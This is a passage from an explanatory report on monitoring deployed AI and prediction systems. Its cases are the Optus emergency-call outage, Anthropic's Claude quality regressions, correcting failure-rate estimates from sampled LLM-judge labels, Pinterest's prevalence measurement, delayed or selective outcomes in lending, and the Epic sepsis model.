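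Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that normal calls were connecting and that national call volumes had shown no sign of a problem. According to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, Rue also said that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. A review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott found that the company did monitor them, but only as a national total. In that total, successful calls from the rest of the country hid the failures in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and far western New South Wales.

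Telstra, which answers 000 calls from every network, didn't notice the outage either. It receives about 32,000 calls a day, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, so the 455 lost calls equalled 1.4% of an average day's total. Telstra said the change was within normal variation. Its systems also recorded no failed calls, because calls that failed inside Optus's network never reached them.

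There were more specific warnings. An alert went off within minutes of the work starting, and Nokia's staff attributed it to the upgrade. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Staff also missed rising call failure rates in checks after the work. Optus first said there had been no alarms. The Nightly's *‘Unbelievable’: Senator slams Optus CEO Stephen Rue* quotes the company's later explanation that "alarms were not acted on at the time".

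Between 10:13 and 14:11, five customers told Optus's call centre that they could not reach 000, and nobody passed the reports on. Rue said in a statement, later released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, that Optus had not detected the failures in its network, so the call centre had no warning of a live problem. The lack of alarms made accurate outside reports easier to overlook, as it had at FirstEnergy in 2003. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 13:31. It told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 14:20, and service returned within minutes.

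Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor adherence to procedure. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, Lorin Hochstein objects that Schott never asks in the review why the decisions made sense to the people who made them. Three reviewers approved the faulty procedure, and the engineer followed it correctly. Hochstein also wonders whether the standard dashboards made the rising failure rate hard to see.

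The objection is strongest for the alerts. Whether it was careless to dismiss them depends on how often earlier upgrades had set off similar alerts without any harm, and Hochstein could not tell from the review how ambiguous the alerts were. The review also lists the national monitoring as a mistake, but that was a design decision, and more care on the night would not have made a national total show which states were failing.

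Optus now monitors emergency-call volumes and failure rates state by state, around the clock. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), had said it would consider the systems meant to alert Optus to faults, according to a briefing from the Department of Infrastructure. In July 2026, ACMA took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The announcement doesn't mention monitoring.

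### Two declines in Claude's quality

Optus had one fault in one part of its network. Anthropic twice had several problems at once with its Claude models, each affecting different traffic. The 2025 dates come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) and InfoQ (2025), and the 2026 dates from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Fault or change | Models affected | Period |
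|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted some outputs | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August 2025; 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next words | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests | 26 August to 5 September 2025 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent, reasoned less by default | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
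| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| An instruction limited the length of replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

InfoQ gives a slightly longer duration for the compiler bug, almost two weeks for Haiku 3.5.

In August 2025, developers complained about worse code and broken or contradictory outputs, and some suspected that Anthropic had secretly changed its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company's internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and it identified them only after many user reports. Those reports were confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms.

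The routing error also looked larger or smaller depending on whether one counted requests or users. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. An unofficial summary by Learn Anthropic puts the peak at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and below 0.0004% on Google's. Yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so an error affecting a small share of requests could affect the same person repeatedly.

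In 2026 users of Claude Code said that it seemed forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent, and that they were reaching their usage limits sooner. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found it hard to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use initially reproduced the problems. Of the three changes involved, two overlapped for 12 days and none was active between 10 and 16 April, so a single quality score could have fallen, recovered and fallen again for unrelated reasons.

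Anthropic's tests had different weaknesses for each change. In the tests, less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable but much faster, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off until users objected. The deletion bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test because it appeared only after a long pause. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

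Several weeks of testing showed no sign of harm from the limit on reply length. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops of that size are easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of 500 test questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is 2.9 percentage points. A three-point drop is then about one standard error, and the test would need almost 1,900 questions for the same drop to equal two standard errors.

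### Choosing which slices to watch

A team can create a slice for each change as it goes live and compare the affected traffic with the rest. Few people would think in advance to track sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but the engineers who shipped the change affecting those sessions knew exactly which ones it applied to. Releasing changes gradually makes the comparison easier because the old and new versions run at the same time. Anthropic now plans to do this for any change that might reduce Claude's intelligence.

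Permanent slices should match the ways a system can break. The retailer's would include region, language, model version and the company that hosts the model. Some slices deserve attention even if they contain little traffic, because failures in them do more harm. Emergency calls are one example, and the retailer's might be questions about an overheating battery. Combining categories can matter too. Optus, for example, needed figures for emergency calls in each state.

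It's safest to define slices by facts that are fixed before the agent replies. "Conversations with more than ten messages" is a poor choice, because a worse agent may turn short, easy conversations into long ones. Adding these easy conversations could lower the slice's failure rate even as the agent gets worse.

### The cost of more slices

Watching every region separately makes it more likely that chance variation in one of them will look like a fault. Suppose the retailer has 33 regions of equal size, each with 60 sampled conversations a day. The table shows the results of different alarm rules. The false alarm figures assume that every region has a true failure rate of 1%.

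| Flags in a region's 60 conversations that set off an alarm | False alarms across all regions | Chance of catching a region at 5% on a given day | Chance of catching a region at 21% on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4 a day | 81% | Over 99% |
| 3 or more | 5 a week | 58% | Over 99% |
| 4 or more | 1 every 10 days | 35% | Over 99% |
| 5 or more | 1 every 3 months | 18% | Over 99% |

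Large failures are easy to catch under any of these rules. For smaller ones, the retailer has to choose between missing them and investigating many healthy regions. Even a region that fails 5% of its customers will have no flags on about one day in 22. A single flag in 60 is a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 9%.

The simplest way to allow for many comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. If the retailer accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm on a given day, each of the 33 regions can have at most a 0.15% chance of a false alarm. A healthy region has a 0.31% chance of four or more flags, which is too high, so the alarm must require at least five flags.

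The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. An engineer calculates how likely each region's result would be if the region were healthy, and ranks these probabilities from lowest to highest. To limit the expected share to 10%, the engineer finds the last position k where the probability is no higher than k/33 × 10%, and raises alarms for that region and all those ranked before it. If the four worst regions had 5, 4, 4 and 3 flags, the procedure would raise alarms for only the first three. Bonferroni would raise one for only the first.

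The retailer can also collect more evidence by having the judge grade another 200 of a region's 3,000 daily conversations whenever it flags three or more of the first 60. A healthy region would have about 2 failures among the 200, a region with a 5% failure rate would have about 10, and one with a 21% rate would have about 42. Healthy regions would trigger the extra grading by chance about five times a week, adding roughly 1,000 conversations to the usual 14,000 a week. The overall failure rate should exclude these extra conversations, because they would give the suspicious regions too much weight.

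The same caution applies to Anthropic's 3% drop, because a team that tests many lines with many evaluations will eventually find a drop by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Percentiles that nobody experienced

Teams often summarise response times with the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of replies arrive. Averaging 95th percentiles across servers or hours gives a number with no clear meaning.

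Suppose ten servers handle equal shares of the retailer's traffic. Nine answer every message in 1 second, and the tenth always takes 11 seconds. The average of the servers' 95th-percentile response times is 2 seconds, but the 95th percentile for all the traffic is 11 seconds, because a tenth of the replies take that long.

Even a correctly calculated percentile can hide the slow server. If that server handled only 3% of the traffic, the true 95th percentile would be 1 second, and all the customers who waited 11 seconds would be in the slowest 5%, above that percentile. The retailer can avoid both problems by storing how many replies fall into each range of times, such as 1 to 2 seconds. Engineers can add these counts across servers and hours before calculating a percentile, or examine each server's counts separately.

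### When the mix of traffic changes

A total can also move in the wrong direction. In this example, customers ask the retailer's agent either simple questions about orders or harder questions about disputed refunds.

| Day | Failures on simple questions | Failures on disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 450 of 90,000 (0.5%) | 550 of 10,000 (5.5%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.0%) |
| After a holiday sale | 280 of 70,000 (0.4%) | 1,500 of 30,000 (5.0%) | 1,780 of 100,000 (1.8%) |
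| After most disputes move to human staff | 679 of 97,000 (0.7%) | 240 of 3,000 (8.0%) | 919 of 100,000 (0.9%) |

After the sale, the agent does better on both kinds of question, but its total failure rate nearly doubles because more of the questions are hard. Once human staff take over most of the disputes, the agent does worse on both kinds, but its total failure rate falls. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the totals might undo a good update after the sale and keep a bad one that went live when staff took over the disputes.

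To remove the effect of the mix, an engineer can apply each day's failure rates to one fixed mix, such as the ordinary day's 90% simple questions and 10% disputes. The adjusted rate is 0.86% after the sale (0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5.0%) and 1.43% after the disputes move. The agent therefore improved in the first case and got worse in the second.

The retailer still needs the ordinary total alongside the adjusted rate, because 1,780 customers got bad service on the day after the sale. It needs the total to decide how many staff should help those customers, and the adjusted rate to decide whether to keep the agent's latest update.

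## Estimating failure rates from samples and automated judges

The calculations for regions and question types counted every flagged conversation as a failure and every other one as sound. But the 1.0% on the retailer's tile comes from a sample of 2,000 conversations and a judge that makes mistakes, so an estimate of the agent's true failure rate has to allow for both.

### What a sample can rule out

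Suppose for now that people read the 2,000 conversations and recognise every failure. If they find 20, the best estimate is 1.0%, but another random sample from the same day might have contained 14 or 27. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation between samples. If the retailer drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 20 failures in 2,000, the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives 0.65% to 1.54%, or 650 to 1,540 of the day's 100,000 conversations.

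A sample can contain no failures even when the rest of the traffic has some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n conversations without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 conversations, the limit is 0.15%, so the agent could still be failing 150 customers a day. For the 200 conversations that people review each week, it is 1.5%, or 1,500 customers a day.

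The rule only covers failures that the reader would have recognised. The ordering agent's shipping gate flagged none of 100 rounds, and from this Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper limit of 3.7% on how often the gate flags a round, using the slightly more cautious Wilson formula. The agent could fail more often than that, because the gate may miss failures.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

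The flagged conversations are a mixture of real failures that the judge caught and sound conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate turns the right-hand side into (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests:

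true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failed conversations as often as sound ones. A small J makes the correction large and unstable.

The ordering-agent study suggests a sensitivity near 0.2, although Zhang and colleagues counted recurring problems instead of individual conversations. With that sensitivity, the tile's 1.0% could mean very different things:

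| Specificity | False flags among the 20 | Corrected failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5,000 |
| 0.995 | About 10 | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0% | 0 |

Checking 200 sound conversations would not show which row is right. Even if the judge flagged none of them, its false-flag rate could be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. A judge with a specificity of 0.99 would still flag none of the 200 about 13% of the time. Showing that the false-flag rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 sound conversations with no false flags. The corrected rate would then lie between 4.5% and 5.0%, assuming the sensitivity is 0.2.

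Reading the 20 flagged conversations takes much less work. If 16 are real failures, correctly flagged failures make up 0.8% of the sample, and dividing by the sensitivity gives a true rate of 4.0%. The specificity is then about 0.998. But reading the flagged conversations isn't enough to estimate the sensitivity, which also depends on the failures that the judge missed.

The correction fails when the judge flags nothing, because the numerator becomes specificity − 1. That is zero or negative, so the corrected rate can't be above zero however many failures there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a 0% rate from a judge can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. If human labels had already established a sensitivity of 0.2, and the judge was still working, zero flags in 2,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 0.75%.

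The same equation shows that the tile's amber threshold is far too high. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.998, a true rate of 2% produces a flagged rate of 0.6%. The tile turns amber at a flagged rate of 2%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 9%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

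The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The last two come from a calibration set, a group of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, their standard error for the corrected rate is:

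√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n conversations, r is the corrected failure rate, q₀ is the specificity and q₁ is the sensitivity. The calibration set contains m₀ sound conversations and m₁ failures.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers have labelled 2,000 random conversations over ten weeks and found 80 failures. The judge flagged 16 of those failures and 4 of the 1,920 sound conversations. The corrected rate for yesterday is 4.0%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 7%. The human labels alone give the same 4.0% with a narrower interval, 3.2% to 5.0%, but they describe the average over ten weeks, so they could miss a change that happened yesterday.

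Lee and colleagues ran their main simulation with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They gave it 1,000 answers to grade and a calibration set of 200, and repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The judge's raw score was too high when true accuracy was below 75% and too low when it was above. At most levels, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

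They also recommend labelling a small pilot set before deciding how many correct and incorrect answers to include in the calibration set. For the retailer's judge, the interval would be narrowest with about three sound conversations per failure, but a random sample has 24 per failure. Adding failures from customers' complaints would improve the balance, but it would bias the estimate of the judge's sensitivity if the judge spots those failures more easily than the ones nobody complains about.

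The correction can be less precise than human labels even with an unlimited number of judged conversations. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when half the cases are failures, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the same number of human labels. That threshold rises to about 97% at a failure rate of 4% and about 99% at 1%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

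Intervals from real evaluations can be very wide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the correction to estimate how often 17 models gave authoritarian answers to questions from psychological questionnaires. Its estimate for GigaChat's open-ended answers was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%. One possible remedy is to rule out implausible judge error rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this while estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together.

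### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the failure rate without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's flagged rate on the large sample and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a small random sample. Suppose people review 200 random conversations and find 8 failures, while the judge flags 2. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low on those conversations, so if the judge flags 1.0% of all the traffic, the estimated failure rate is 1.0% + 3.0% = 4.0%.

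A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

Setting the judge's weight, λ, to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 excludes the judge's output. Software sets λ to minimize the estimate's uncertainty, so a poor judge gets little weight.

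Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. Their proof assumes that the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. In simulations with 2,000 cases and 20, 100 or 200 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

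They found a similar gap in real votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair and treating only 10% of them as known. The average 90% interval for Claude's share of the votes was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is as precise as the best possible method in large samples. Another method with the same large-sample precision estimates the failure rate separately among flagged and unflagged conversations, then weights each rate by that group's share of all conversations and adds them. If 16 of the retailer's 20 flagged conversations are failures, and people find 6 failures in a random sample of 200 unflagged ones, the estimate is 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.8%, with an interval of about 2% to 7%.

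The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over ordinary prediction-powered inference when the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the live traffic. Suppose the retailer deliberately collected 100 failures and 100 sound conversations. The judge would miss about 80 of the failures, so ordinary prediction-powered inference would add about 40 percentage points and estimate a failure rate of 41%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still work because it uses the judge's error rates within each group. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the judge's behaviour fixed while varying the share of correct answers in the calibration set.

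### When the judge's error rates change

Both methods can fail if the judge behaves differently on live traffic than on the calibration set. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent makes mistakes that sound more plausible, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The true failure rate stays at 4%, but the flagged rate falls from 1.0% to 0.6%. If the manager corrects the flagged rate using the old sensitivity and specificity, the estimate falls to 2%, and the manager may wrongly conclude that the failure rate has halved.

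The correction makes this error larger. The change in the judge's behaviour lowered the flagged rate by 0.4 percentage points, and dividing by a J of about 0.2 turned that into a 2-point error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this amplification can make a worse model look better with high apparent confidence. On one set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a shared calibration set.

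Successive versions of one agent can cause the same problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent on 250 programming tasks, using the projects' own tests as the reference. Reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of this came from sampling noise, which the correction amplifies. But the judges also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, perhaps because those patches looked more convincing.

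Many teams check a judge by having it regrade a fixed set of old, human-labelled outputs. This can reveal a change in the judge, but Li points out that it can't reveal errors the judge makes on a new agent's outputs, because the set doesn't include those outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that even when systems answer the same questions, differences in the style or length of their responses can change how the judge's scores relate to quality. The paper's test compares calibrated scores with human labels for the new responses. If the average difference isn't zero, the team should recalibrate or stop reporting an absolute rate.

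Asking the judge several times does not always help. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a majority vote makes a judge more accurate on cases it usually gets right and less accurate on cases it usually gets wrong. If a judge had a 20% chance of flagging each failure on every independent attempt, a majority vote over three attempts would catch only about 10% of failures.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

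Pinterest has used a language model to estimate failure rates every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a particular policy. An image that a million people see therefore counts far more than one that ten people see.

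Because violations are rare, a plain random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest gives each item a weight equal to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models, plus a small allowance so that low-scoring items can still enter the sample. For each item, software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, up to the day's quota, so widely seen, risky items are the most likely to be selected.

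This sample contains too many violations, so the software reweights it. Each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, p:

prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

The model labels each selected item 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If an item's risk score makes it ten times as likely to be selected as another item with the same number of views, its label counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. The risk score affects which items the model labels but is never used as a label, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

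Pinterest's dashboard shows an interval for each estimate and an effective sample size, which indicates how much the unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights used in the estimate, divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 items had a weight of 1 and one item had a weight of 50, it would be 149² / (99 + 2,500), or about 8.5, so the 100 labels would be roughly as informative as nine with equal weights.

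Risk scores should therefore influence the sample, but not too strongly. In Pinterest's simulation, including them narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar weakness in other reweighting methods. When the samples covered the failures poorly, these methods could give estimates that were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear. Plain random sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures.

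In production, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With typical samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to a policy's usual level. It also uses the same sample to make estimates for subgroups such as countries.

The model's labelling errors matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million views go to violating content, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 violating views and wrongly flags 999 of the others. More than half of the measured positives are false, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

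Before launching a new measure, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. It then keeps sending people a subsample, drawn with the same kind of probability sampling as the main sample, so that the error rates reflect what users see. It normally publishes the uncorrected prevalence, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction if the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or if the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

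At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the first of these limits requires a false-positive rate below 0.01%. By the rule of three, establishing that would take about 30,000 harmless items with no false positives, even if all items were weighted equally.

The system alerts the person on call when the weekly change is larger than its detection limit. Because false positives push the estimate up when violations are rare, Pinterest treats an increase as suspect until someone investigates it. The model labels the same items again, and policy experts review the positives that affect the estimate most. If the model was wrong, the team measures its error rates again, applies the correction and recalculates the affected days.

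This design is stronger than a fixed judge with an occasional human check, but the evidence comes from the company that built it. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how close its measures are to the limits for label error. Dobi and colleagues also say that ambiguous policies and changing topics, which labelling more items would not fix, often cause more daily variation than sampling does.

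### Can automated judges replace human review?

Dobi and colleagues argue that their model performs about as well as human reviewers. In internal tests, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was within about 0.5% of the reviewers' score. The model also costs less than a tenth as much as human review and makes daily measurement possible. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite position on conversational agents. They want people who read whole conversations to remain the main source of evidence, and they call automated judging a "regression floor", a cheap way to catch known faults that return.

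Pinterest's model labels one item at a time against a detailed written policy, whereas the ordering agent's faults often involve several messages, as when a customer's "confirm" refers to an order from three messages earlier. The judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving it the state of the cart before and after each message, but have not tested this.

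*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that more information can help a judge. Its judge can search the full record of an agent's actions and has a list of what the agent was forbidden to do. In a blind audit, it missed none of 36 violations, although it wrongly flagged some permitted behaviour. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%, by the rule of three. The task is easier than judging customer service in one respect, because a forbidden action leaves a trace in the log.

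For one Pinterest policy, sensitivity also varied across individual models and prompts, from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

Automated labelling is a good choice when the judge has all the evidence a person would use, the rules are stable, and people keep checking random samples of current outputs. Human review should be the main method when failures are new, depend on events across a conversation, or can't be identified without information the judge lacks. It also matters more when the agent changes often, because each change can alter the judge's error rates.

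The retailer's judge is poor at estimating the failure rate. Li gives a formula for how much a judge adds to a set of human labels, based on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those labels. With a true failure rate of 4%, a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.998, the judge makes 200 human labels as informative as at most about 236 human labels alone. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it would make them as informative as about 1,300.

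Even so, the current judge can give an early warning of a large change. If the true failure rate doubled to 8% overnight, the judge would flag about 36 conversations the next day instead of 20, an increase that is unlikely to happen by chance. The reviewers would take a week to see a comparable increase, from the usual 8 failures to about 16. The warning depends on the judge's sensitivity staying the same, so it is more reliable after an outdated returns policy enters the system than after a change to the agent's style.

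To estimate the failure rate as precisely as possible, the reviewers should spend about 195 of their 200 weekly reviews on conversations that the judge did not flag. Only about 3% of those conversations are failures, but because the judge's sensitivity is 0.2, they include 3,200 of the agent's 4,000 failures a day.

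## Judging performance when true outcomes are late, missing or changed

The retailer's reviewers can usually find a failure by reading the conversation. Reviewers can't do that for a model that predicts whether a borrower will default or a patient will get worse, because the right answer depends on what happens after the prediction. The outcome may come too late to help, it may never become visible, or someone may change it by acting on the prediction.

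### Loans too young to default

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month. With its old model, about 60 of each month's loans default within a year, 30 of them in the first six months. Six months ago the lender switched to a new model. Even if the new borrowers are just as risky, a dashboard that divides defaults so far by loans made will show about 6% for loans made a year ago and 3% for loans made six months ago, so the new model will seem to have halved the default rate.

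A fair comparison uses loans of the same age. If 45 of the new model's first 1,000 loans have defaulted after six months, compared with the usual 30, the new model is probably doing worse. Half of the old model's defaults came in the first six months, so the lender can project 45 / 0.5 = 90 defaults by the end of the year, or 9.0%. This assumes that the new borrowers default at the same pace as the old ones. By the time the lender knows the true figure, it will have made another 11,000 loans with the new model.

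### Applicants who never get a loan

The lender also refuses 600 applicants a month and never finds out whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions select which cases get an outcome.

Suppose the model predicts that 20% of the 600 refused applicants, or 120 people, would default. If only 36 of them (6%) would actually default, the refused applicants would be as safe as the approved borrowers and refusing them would be pointless, but the dashboard would look the same. For all 1,600 applicants, the lender's data are compatible with any default rate from 3.8% (60 defaults) to 41% (660 defaults).

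The lender can narrow this range by approving a few of the refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of them and 6 default, the group's estimated default rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 29%. That is consistent with the model's prediction of 20% and makes 6% unlikely. The random approvals lead to a few extra defaults, and the lender still has to wait a year for the result.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

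Suppose a hospital's model scores 1,000 patients and raises alerts for 150. Without the alerts, 100 patients would deteriorate, including 60 of the 150 who triggered alerts. Staff act on the alerts and prevent half of those 60 cases.

| | If staff ignored the alerts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 850 | 40 of 850 |
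| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

The 30 patients whom the alerts helped count as false alarms. If staff had prevented all 60 cases, none of the model's alerts would appear correct. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%.

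Acting on predictions can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours therefore get priority, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

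Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, only 30 patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long. Twenty more people die, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. AUROC, a common measure of medical models, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score rose because the policy widened the survival gap that the model had predicted.

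### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic released a second version in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

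Outside researchers have tested both versions. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 at the same university. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled these results with those of nine other hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

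| Version and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Version 1, *External Validation* | 0.63 |
| Version 1, Patel and colleagues, pooled | 0.65 |
| Version 1, Kamran and colleagues, all predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
| Version 1, same study, only predictions before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Version 1, same study, only predictions before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
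| Version 2, Epic's own figures | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues, range across four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

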